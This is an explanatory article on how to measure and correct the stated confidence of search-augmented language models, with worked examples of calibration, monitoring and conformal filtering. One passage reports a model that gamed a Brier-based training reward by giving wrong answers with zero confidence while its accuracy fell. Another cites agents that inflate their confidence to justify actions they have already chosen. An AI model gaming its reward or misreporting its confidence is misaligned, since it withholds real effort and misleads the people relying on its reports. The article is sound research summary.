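The text that a search returns may not help a model answer the question. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools with results that are easier to interpret affect a model's confidence in the same way as search. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in three set-ups: without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that trained it to use the tool. The tool was a search engine when the questions were factual and a program that runs Python code when they were mathematical. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on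 the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that search and code affect confidence differently because they fail differently. A faulty program often stops with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns pages, whether or not they contain the answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the two tools also served different kinds of questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, about two thirds of the rise in confidence came with the training. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers in training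 can make a model overconfident even without search. But training can't be the whole explanation, because confidence fell when the tool was code.

After the model was trained with search, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy probably narrowed, but the remaining wrong answers became harder to recognise. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training with it. If the model without search was about 88% confident on every question, it was overconfident by about 72 points, compared with an ECE of 53 points after training. A builder who looked only at ECE would miss the change in the wrong answers.

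### Better evidence and an easier task

The most favourable result for retrieval comes from climate science. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with a confidence level, from "low" to "very high". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Three people without expertise in climate science scored 36.2%.

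The model had to work out how confident the experts were in each statement, which is a different task from judging its own answers. The IPCC prints that confidence directly after each statement in reports that anyone can find online, so a search that found the statement would usually have found the label too. The result suggests that a system can accurately pass on a published grade of certainty, which would be useful where a clinical guideline prints one, but it doesn't show that search helps a model to recognise its own mistakes.

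The same study found that text the model writes itself can also raise its confidence. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose confidence labels that were 6% too high on average when it answered immediately and 21% too high when it could reason for up to 384 tokens. Its accuracy improved slightly with a little reasoning, then fell below the starting level with more.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of evidence quality by changing only the search method while keeping the questions and document collection the same. It used 830 questions that require a long search through about 100,000 documents. The models ran their own searches, using either keyword search or a much better encoder-based method. The better method raised the accuracy of all nine models that stated a confidence and lowered the calibration error of seven.

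| Model | Accuracy, keyword search | Accuracy, better search | Calibration error, keyword search | Calibration error, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |

These models are now old, but the comparison is still the best evidence that poor searches cause part of the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues' results for a small model are consistent with this. When the model answered short factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it was right 35% of the time and its ECE was 61 points. With a live web search it was right 76% of the time, so even if it had been 100% confident in every answer, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 24 points.

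Evidence quality doesn't fully explain how well a model is calibrated. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same accuracy in both conditions, yet GPT-4.1's calibration error was three to four times as large. o3 became less well calibrated as its evidence improved.

### Calibration of stronger models that browse

Newer models also state too much confidence when the search is hard. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 questions that require combining facts from several Korean websites, and allowed each model ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 did best, with 45.7% of its answers right, but its calibration error was 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini were both right about 30% of the time, with calibration errors of 18% and 38%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was right only 11% of the time, with an error of 57%.

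More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but a builder couldn't have predicted a model's calibration from its accuracy. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5. The questions are deliberately obscure, so a system that answers from a hospital's own guidelines should do much better. Because no model answered without searching, the test can't show how much of the overconfidence came from the retrieved text.

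Confidence that is much too high can still be useful for ranking answers. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two large open models to state their confidence after long web searches. At most 53% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94% were right, and almost none of those below 70% were. The researchers then let a model attempt each question up to ten times, stopping once its confidence passed a threshold set on other questions. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, was right 33.8% of the time with a single attempt and 52.1% with this method, which took fewer than four attempts on average. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%.

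The prompt may have inflated the stated confidence, because it told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. But inflated confidence has also been found in agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three ways of asking an agent for its confidence all gave scores well above its success rate, though the scores were still useful for ranking. The paper suggests this happens because an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen. It also cites a survey which found that stated confidence becomes more inflated and less reliable as the model's input gets longer.

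*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compares the forecasts of ten leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with and without search. Each model estimated the probability of 150 events that people were betting on in a prediction market, at five dates before each outcome was known. Search lowered every model's overall Brier score, a measure of forecast error, but raised it in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and for seven of the ten models on political questions. On those questions, GPT-5.2's Brier score was about equal to the market's without search and 48% higher with it.

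Each topic had only 30 events and the researchers gave no margins of error, so the result for politics could partly be chance. A Brier score also reflects discrimination as well as calibration, and predicting an event differs from finding an answer that is already in a document. Still, this is good evidence that search helps strong models give better probabilities on average, an improvement not seen in small models working from poor passages.

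The findings from small models therefore apply only partly to stronger ones. Much stronger models are still overconfident after difficult searches, and their stated confidence is still useful for ranking, but the size of the error differs. None of these studies tested whether irrelevant passages still raise the confidence of the newest models. A builder can check this by giving the model a few hundred questions from the system's log, each paired with passages retrieved for a different question. If the model's average confidence does not fall well below its usual level, users cannot rely on the score to tell them when a search has failed. The check needs no expert grading because it compares only the confidence scores.

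### Training a model to allow for poor evidence

Xuan and colleagues also tried to correct the overconfidence through the training reward. They began with Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward, which gives 0 points to any answer with 0% confidence, whether right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Qwen2.5-3B seems to have learned to do this. On Natural Questions, its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

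Their alternative, the margin-separated reward, keeps right and wrong answers apart. For a stated confidence *q*, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0. If the two weights have the same value *β* and the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

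$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p + \beta p^2 - \beta (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when *q* equals *p*, so honest confidence still earns the highest average reward, though not with unequal weights. On a hard question with a 10% chance of success, an honest model averages 0.11 points with *β* = 1, compared with only 0.01 under the earlier reward, which makes trying more worthwhile.

After training with this reward, the model had an accuracy of 45.5% on Natural Questions and an ECE of 0.30. When the weights are equal, the formula amounts to the earlier reward with less weight on the Brier term. Training with the earlier reward and a Brier weight of one third gave nearly the same result (44.5% and 0.31), so the extra credit for being right seems to matter more than the particular formula.

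Liu and colleagues took a different approach and trained their models to judge the passages before stating a confidence. They set three rules for what a model should do:

- If the passages contradict each other, it should give the answer and confidence that it would have given without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should answer as if they were not there.
- If no passage helps, it should rely on its own knowledge.

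To produce training examples, the researchers had each model answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The model answered each question several times. Each time, it judged whether the question could be answered from each passage, judged the passages as a group, and then gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't follow the rules, then kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score for each question. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

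After training that included judgements of the passages, the four models' average ECEs on questions with a mix of helpful and unhelpful passages fell from 0.37–0.44 to 0.26–0.34, and AUROC rose for all four. Training on the same answers and confidences without those judgements helped less and worsened calibration in two of the models, so practice at judging passages seems to matter. But an average gap of 26 points or more between confidence and accuracy is still far too large for a percentage shown to users.

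The rule for contradictions also suits trivia better than medicine or law. In these tests, a model had invented the contradictory passages, so it was reasonable to rely on the tested model's memory instead. But a model may have learned only an outdated guideline, and its memory can't be used to determine which country's drug label applies to a patient.

A builder who can't retrain the model can put the rules in the prompt. In the same test, this lowered the average ECE of all four models; Llama's fell from 0.41 to 0.31. It also lowered the AUROC of the other three models, so their confidence became more accurate on average but less useful for finding wrong answers.

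## Turning raw signals into a calibrated score

Signals such as sufficient context, support and agreement between samples have different scales, and most are not probabilities. A builder can use graded answers to combine these signals into one score, then adjust that score to match how often the answers are right.

### Splitting the graded answers

Suppose the builder has 1,200 graded answers from the system's log. One reasonable split uses 500 to fit a model that combines the signals, 200 to fit a correction map (a rule that converts each score into a better calibrated one) and 500 for the test. The builder then freezes the combining model and the map, along with the language model, the prompts and the search settings, and runs the test once. A builder who sees the result, changes something and tests again on the same 500 answers will get an overly optimistic result.

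A calibration map can look much better on the answers used to fit it than on other answers. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) corrected the confidence of Laya, a small model that sorts texts such as customer complaints into categories. One flexible map had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 on the answers used to fit it and 0.108 on other answers, averaged over types of question. Builders with few graded answers can use cross-fitting, as Khan and Misri did. They split the answers into five parts, fitted the map on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been scored.

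A random split can still overstate how well calibration works, because near-duplicate questions may end up in both the fitting and test data. Laya's average ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when the researchers split the data at random, but only to 0.099 when they held out one source of questions at a time. Questions that depend on the same guideline should therefore stay in the same part of the split.

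### Combining the signals

The usual tool for combining signals is logistic regression, which works with log-odds. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, its odds are 3 to 1 and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1. The model multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Here is an invented example:

$$\text{log-odds} = -1.0 + 1.6\,(\text{context sufficient}) + 1.2\,(\text{support}) + 0.8\,(\text{agreement of samples})$$

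$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

Suppose the search finds the right labetalol label, so context sufficiency is 1. The support checker scores the answer's stated dose at 0.9, and eight of ten samples agree with that dose. The log-odds are −1.0 + 1.6 + 1.08 + 0.64 = 2.32, which converts to a score of 91%.

Now suppose the passages give no dose for this kind of patient. Sufficiency is 0 and support is 0.4, but all ten samples agree. The log-odds are −1.0 + 0 + 0.48 + 0.8, or 0.28, and the score is only 57%. Agreement can't outweigh the missing evidence, because sufficient context multiplies the odds by about five and perfect agreement multiplies them by only 2.2.

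In a real system, the fitting program chooses the weights that make the experts' verdicts most probable. If agreement adds no information once the other signals are known, its weight will be close to zero. *AB-RAG* instead takes a weighted sum of three signals and clips it to between 0 and 1. That range doesn't make the result a probability. If the weights add up to 1 and all three signals are 0.8, the score is 0.8 however often such answers are right.

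The logistic model assumes that each signal adds the same amount whatever the other signals are. This may be wrong, since agreement probably means less when the language model has no evidence and is repeating something from memory. The builder can add a term for that combination of signals, but each extra weight requires more data. A common rule of thumb is at least ten wrong answers per weight, so 500 answers with 50 mistakes support about five weights.

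### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If the combined score is still too high or too low on the next 200 answers, a correction map can adjust it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compares the three standard maps. For a score *c*, with logit(*c*) = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), they are

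$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Temperature scaling:} \quad & \hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\text{logit}(c)/T\right) \\
\text{Platt scaling:} \quad & \hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\right) \\
\text{Isotonic regression:} \quad & \hat{c} = g(c), \text{ where } g \text{ never decreases and minimises } \sum_i (y_i - g(c_i))^2
\end{aligned}$$

Temperature scaling adjusts one number, *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 pushes scores away from it. Platt scaling adds a shift, *b*, which makes it a logistic regression with the old score as its only signal. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score, merges neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order, and uses each group's observed accuracy as its new score.

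The table shows all three fitted to the invented test of 200 answers used earlier to explain ECE.

| Original score | Accuracy | Temperature (*T* = 2.03) | Platt (*a* = 0.52, *b* = −0.07) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 48% | 45% |

Temperature scaling can't change a score of 50% or move any other score across 50%. Shen proves that if every score is above 50% and accuracy is below it, the ECE after temperature scaling must be larger than the gap between 50% and the accuracy. Temperature scaling therefore could not bring the ECE below 0.276 for a small Qwen model that got 22.4% of one set of questions right. It left the ECE at 0.283, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.060. A RAG system that often answers without sufficient context could have the same problem. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration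 of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, and notes that it is a special case of Platt scaling.

Platt scaling fails when the true relation between score and accuracy does not follow its S-shaped curve, as *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) notes. It can also break down when scores almost perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones in a small group. In one such group, Khan and Misri's slope *a* reached nearly 80,000 before they limited the fitting program's step size.

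Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with little data it also fits random noise. In a group of 25 cases, it gave every case a confidence of exactly 0% or 100%. Khan and Misri recommend limiting its output to between 2% and 98%, or using a simpler mapping for small groups.

They also measured how many graded cases per question type each method needed to cut the average ECE by at least 35%. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. Their version of temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of all the options together, so it can give a confidence below 50% when there are more than two options. With 320 cases per type, Platt scaling did best. The data were synthetic and a language model wrote the labels, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also reported a substantial improvement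 on mathematical questions with only 50 graded answers.

Platt scaling is a sensible default. Isotonic regression is an option when there are several hundred graded answers and the reliability diagram has a shape that Platt scaling can't fit. Fitting a calibration map takes far fewer graded answers than testing whether it works, and testing a "95% sure" label still takes hundreds.

### Why a correction can't improve the ranking

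A strictly increasing map *g* from raw to corrected scores keeps answers in the same order, so $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. AUROC depends only on this order, so it doesn't change. A threshold on the raw scores can select any set of answers that a threshold on the corrected scores can.

Shen's results for Gemma3-1B, a very small model, are an extreme example. The model answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.030, but the AUROC was 0.516. The corrected scores closely matched the model's low overall accuracy, but were almost useless for identifying which answers were right.

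Isotonic regression also keeps the order of the scores but creates ties. In Shen's tests, it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, and sometimes into one. This leaves fewer places to put a threshold.

Using a separate calibration map for each type of question can improve the overall ranking, because it shifts the scores of some groups of answers relative to others. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. A single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, but a separate temperature for each type lowered it to 0.039. The error rate among answers scored at 90% or more fell from 16.0% to 5.8%, although slightly fewer answers scored that high. In a RAG system, the natural groups are answers with and without sufficient context. The logistic model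 already separates these groups because sufficiency is one of its signals.

### CalibRAG and the user's decision

All these methods estimate the chance that the answer is right. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead estimate the chance that a user who reads the answer will make the right decision. Their system, CalibRAG, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a forecasting function *f*(*t*, *q*, *d*). Here *q* is the query, *d* is a retrieved document and *t* describes how the user behaves. The aim is a score that is calibrated for the user's decisions, so that for every score *β*

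$$P(\text{the user's decision is right} \mid f(t,q,d) = \beta) = \beta$$

To produce training data, the researchers retrieved 20 documents for each query and had a language model write guidance from each one. A Llama model played the user and made ten decisions from each piece of guidance, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. If seven of the ten were right, the target for that query and document was 0.7. The researchers then trained a lightly modified copy of the Llama model to predict these targets from the query and the document alone.

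CalibRAG scores 20 retrieved documents before writing anything and picks the one with the highest score. If that score is below 50%, the system can rewrite the query and search again.

On Natural Questions with keyword search, 42.7% of the decisions made with CalibRAG were correct, compared with 34.4% to 39.4% for four other ways of training a model to give its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for the best of the others. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the forecasting function. On another set of questions, the ECE was 0.08 even without the step that picks the best document, and 0.06 with it.

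CalibRAG also had the lowest ECE on three sets of medical questions, although its training included none. But on two of them the ECE was still 0.23 and 0.24, which is too large to justify showing clinicians the score as a percentage. On the third it averaged 0.06 but varied widely between training runs.

No people took part in the study. The value *t* controls how randomly the Llama model picks its words. The researchers describe it as reflecting traits such as risk tolerance, but they offer no evidence that people vary in the same way. CalibRAG kept its advantage when two other language models simulated the user, but that is weak evidence about how it would work with doctors. A pharmacist would probably reject a 200 mg starting dose that a patient would accept, so the same answer would need a different score for each. Users also see the score, which can change the decision it predicts. Until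 a builder has data from real users, it is safer to predict whether the answer is right. Scoring a document before writing the answer would work for that target too.

### A correction fitted before retrieval

A correction map also depends on what the model had read when the builder collected the graded answers. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested what happens when a system keeps using the same map as it gathers more evidence.

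Three models answered questions that require combining facts from several passages. Each gave an answer and a confidence with no passages (depth zero), and again after each of three rounds of passages. Chhikara fitted an isotonic map for each model on 4,910 questions at depth zero, then tested it unchanged at every depth on 2,457 others. The table gives the ECE in percentage points before and after applying the map.

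| Depth | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| 2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| 3 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

The map helped at depths one and two, but at depth three it was worse than no correction for all three models. It greatly reduced stated confidences of about 93%, which was appropriate when the models had no documents. After three rounds, Mistral stated 90% or more for almost every question and was right on 79% of those, but the map cut these scores to an average of 56%.

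The passages came from a fixed plan that always included the supporting evidence along with distracting passages. A real search that keeps finding irrelevant pages could cause the opposite error, overconfidence, because such pages can raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate.

Chhikara then simulated a system that answered once its score reached 70% and otherwise ran another round of retrieval. With corrected scores, Mistral answered only 7.3% of the questions in the harder set, down from 99.7%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, still far below the 70% expected from the threshold. One likely reason is that the correction was fitted to both question sets together, and the easier set supplied three quarters of the data.

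For a system that searches repeatedly, the builder should therefore fit a separate map for each number of searches, or include that number as a signal in the logistic model. The graded answers should be the final ones the system delivers. The score estimates only whether the current answer is right, so deciding whether to search again requires a separate estimate of whether another search would help. In Chhikara's test, an extra round turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time, but a low score doesn't show which of these will happen.

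### Changes after release

A score that passed its test can become unreliable when the language model, the documents or the users change. A new model is the easiest change to prepare for. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed audit set of cases with known answers, rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and reverting to the old version if the results are much worse. The old correction map may also not suit the new model. Shen found that sharing one temperature across models roughly doubled the ECE compared with fitting one for each model and task.

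When documents change, the builder should rerun the questions that depend on them. Someone also has to update the reference answers, or the audit will count answers that follow a new guideline as errors.

Changes in users are harder to detect. Khan and Misri simulated such a change by putting Laya's test questions into capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A calibration map fitted on the normal text lowered the average ECE to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116.

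The time since a calibrator was last fitted is a poor guide to when it needs refitting. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of click-prediction models over several days, found that calibration error did not grow steadily, contrary to its hypothesis. When the scores were off, refitting on a recent slice of data usually corrected them.

### Delayed and biased feedback

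Users' ratings are the easiest evidence to collect after release, but they can be misleading. In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. One in five users with a wrong answer clicks "thumbs down", and one in fifty with a right answer clicks "thumbs up". That makes 20 negative ratings and 18 positive ones, so judging by the ratings, the system seems to be right 47% of the time instead of 90%.

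User ratings can give a very inaccurate picture of a system's quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a system whose ratings implied a quality of 34% when the estimated true figure was 83%. The paper proposes a correction that groups conversations by topic and allows for how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. In simulations, the corrected estimate was within 4 to 13 points of the truth if the operator already knew roughly how often each kind of user responds, and off by 22 to 33 points otherwise. Even the smaller errors are too large for checking a 95% confidence label. Ratings also can't reveal mistakes that users don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

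Outcomes are more informative but can arrive late. A pharmacist may correct a dose the same day, while a court may take months to reject a legal argument. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration from patterns in new patients' data without waiting for outcomes. This could serve as an early warning, but having experts grade a random sample of recent answers is still the most dependable check. The sample should include answers the system withheld, so that the experts can tell whether it withholds too many.

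*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such a routine at a recommendation service. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 machine-written explanations. The sample includes extra explanations for new items, where problems are most likely, so a builder who copies this routine would need to weight the results to match normal traffic before comparing them with the scores.

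To make these checks possible, the system has to log, for each answer:

- the question, the answer, the date and the number of searches
- the retrieved passages, with the version of each document
- every raw signal, and the score before and after correction
- the versions of the language model, prompt, search index and correction map
- whether the user saw the answer, and any later verdict

The raw signals should be unrounded. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals, and many of these were zero. The best temperature adjustment for one type of question ranged from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on what value they substituted for the zeros.

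### An alarm rule

Suppose the system gives many answers a score of about 90%. Each week, an expert grades a random 100 of them. If the score is accurate, about 10 should be wrong, and the builder investigates if 17 or more are. An accurate score will trigger an investigation by chance in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the chance of an investigation in any given week is 81%. If it has fallen only to 85%, the chance is about 33%, so detecting the drop takes three weeks on average. At five minutes per answer, the grading takes a little over eight hours a week.

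This rule forgets each week's result. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a running total that carries the evidence forward:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + W_t)$$

$W_t$ compares how probable the latest outcome is if the score has gone wrong with how probable it is if the score is still right. Suppose the builder wants to detect when the odds behind a 90% score have halved, which lowers accuracy to about 82%. Then each wrong answer adds 0.60 to the total and each right one subtracts 0.10, but the total never goes below zero. The builder sets the alarm level by simulation. In the researchers' simulations, which used a wide range of scores, false alarms came after about 230 cases on average and real ones after 28 to 43.

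After an alarm, the builder should find out what changed before refitting anything. If most of the mistakes come from one outdated guideline, the builder should replace that document, because a new correction map would also lower the scores of good answers. If the mistakes are spread across many topics, the builder can refit the map on some recent answers and test it on others. If AUROC has fallen, a new map won't be enough, so the builder has to refit the logistic model or find better signals.

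## Withholding answers and claims below a threshold

A calibrated score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. In selective answering, the system shows an answer only when its score passes a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what users do when they get no answer.

### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

The penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks also works with harm in place of points. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *k* and declining is worth 0, the system should show an answer only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

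$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The confidence threshold for showing a dose is 80% if a wrong dose does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a benchmark to base the penalty on real harms, because these vary by application and user group. A hospital building a system for its own staff can do so more easily, since it can ask its pharmacists how bad a wrong dose is and use a lower *k* for questions about visiting hours.

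If the builder doesn't choose a threshold, the model's training in effect sets one. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, which implies a *k* of about 3.3. Kumaran and colleagues found that this point was 39% for Gemma 3 27B, which implies a *k* of 0.6, as if a wrong answer did less harm than a right one did good. When Gemma was given an explicit threshold, a one-point rise in its confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. This is another reason to apply the threshold in code.

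### Fewer answers and fewer errors

In the invented test of 200 answers, the three groups had original scores of 95%, 80% and 50% but were right 80%, 70% and 45% of the time. The table shows the results as the system answers more of the questions. The net value is the number of right answers minus *k* times the number of wrong ones.

| Groups answered | Questions answered | Wrong answers among them | Net value, *k* = 2 | Net value, *k* = 4 | Net value, *k* = 9 |
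|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top group | 50% | 20% | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| Top two groups | 80% | 23.75% | 46 | −30 | −220 |
| All | 100% | 30% | 20 | −100 | −400 |

With *k* = 2, the system should answer the top two groups. With *k* = 4, the top group only breaks even, and with *k* = 9 no group qualifies, so the system should not answer. A builder who trusted the original scores would still show the top group's 100 answers at *k* = 9, because their 95% score is above the 90% threshold, and 20 of those answers would be wrong.

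Withholding answers removes too few errors for the number of questions declined, and changing the threshold can't fix this because the scores rank answers badly (their AUROC is 0.655). Declining half the questions lowers the error rate on the rest only from 30% to 20%, whereas a perfect ranking would let the system answer 70% of the questions without a mistake.

### Conformal factuality

Declining a whole answer also discards the parts that were right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed removing only the doubtful claims. Their method, conformal factuality, uses graded answers to choose a cut-off so that, for example, 90% of the filtered answers contain no wrong claim. With 99 graded answers, it works like this:

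1. Experts mark every claim in the 99 answers as right or wrong, and the system gives each claim a score, such as how well the retrieved passages support it.
2. For each answer, the builder finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only right claims. If the system keeps claims that score above the cut-off, this is the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim.
3. The builder sorts the 99 cut-offs and takes the 90th smallest.
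4. The system removes every claim in a new answer that does not score above this cut-off, and a model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

In an invented example of the second step, an answer for a doctor in Ohio makes four claims about labetalol: it treats high blood pressure (score 0.95), the starting dose is 100 mg twice daily (0.90), the doctor should wait 14 days before raising the dose (0.75), and the drug also comes as an injection (0.60). Only the 14-day wait is wrong, because it comes from the British label. The lowest safe cut-off is therefore 0.75, and removing every claim at or below it also removes the true claim about the injection.

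The reason for taking the 90th smallest is that a new answer has a lowest safe cut-off too, although nobody knows it yet. If the new answer resembles the old ones, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking with the other 99. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so every claim that remains is right. With *n* graded answers and a target error rate of α, the builder takes the cut-off with rank

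$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 10% target needs at least nine graded answers and a 5% target at least 19. With fewer, the rank is larger than *n*, and the system has to remove everything.

The proof holds for any score, even a random one, but filtering with a poor score removes many true claims as well as false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by counting how many of five other sampled answers contained it. They had GPT-4 answer, without retrieved documents, 50 questions from each of three sets. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points.

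### An average over similar cases

The 90% is an average over many answers and over the sets of graded answers the builder might have collected. With any one set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

A 90% guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so an individual patient's chance of getting an error-free answer may be lower. Suppose 80% of the questions concern common conditions and 20% rare ones. If the filtered answers are free of errors 96% of the time for common conditions and 66% for rare ones, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that when one cut-off was used for all biographies written by GPT-3.5, errors were more common for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Ye, Pan and Li, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled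 LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, warn of the same problem with hard and easy questions.

A builder can set a separate cut-off for each of a few groups of cases, although an exact guarantee for every kind of case is impossible without strong assumptions. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, did this for five collections of medical questions, and the share of correct answers was close to the target in each. Because every group needs its own graded answers, this works for cardiology and paediatrics but not for hundreds of rare diseases.

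The Conformal-RAG system also adapts the method to retrieved documents. For each passage, it multiplies the passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. The highest product becomes the claim's score. With a target of 85% on biographies, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims, while a version without documents removed 86.8%. Much of this difference probably arises because a model given the right page makes fewer false claims to begin with.

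Similarity is a weak test of truth, so filtering by similarity score can also remove true claims. When asked how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail, the system wrote that there is no exact waiting time for the body to process alcohol. GPT-4o, which did the grading, marked this claim as true, but the filter removed it because its score of 0.231 was below the cut-off of 0.257. Feng and colleagues count the removal as a benefit because the claim does not answer the question, but a patient might still want to know that no exact time exists.

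The guarantee also lapses when the documents, the model or the users change, because new answers no longer resemble the graded ones. It can fail even without such a change, as it did when Geissler and colleagues filtered retrieved passages. (The same filtering worked for Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, who met their targets on two collections of documents.)

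### Empty answers

An answer with no claims left contains no wrong claims, so conformal factuality counts it as correct. A system could meet any target by removing everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore added measures of what is left after filtering:

- the share of answers that keep at least one claim
- the share of those non-empty answers in which every claim is right
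- the share of all answers with enough correct information to answer the question
- the same share, counting only questions for which the unfiltered answer had enough

The last measure shows how much damage the filter itself does. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, filtering kept correct steps of a calculation but removed the result, so the remaining text was accurate but didn't answer the question.

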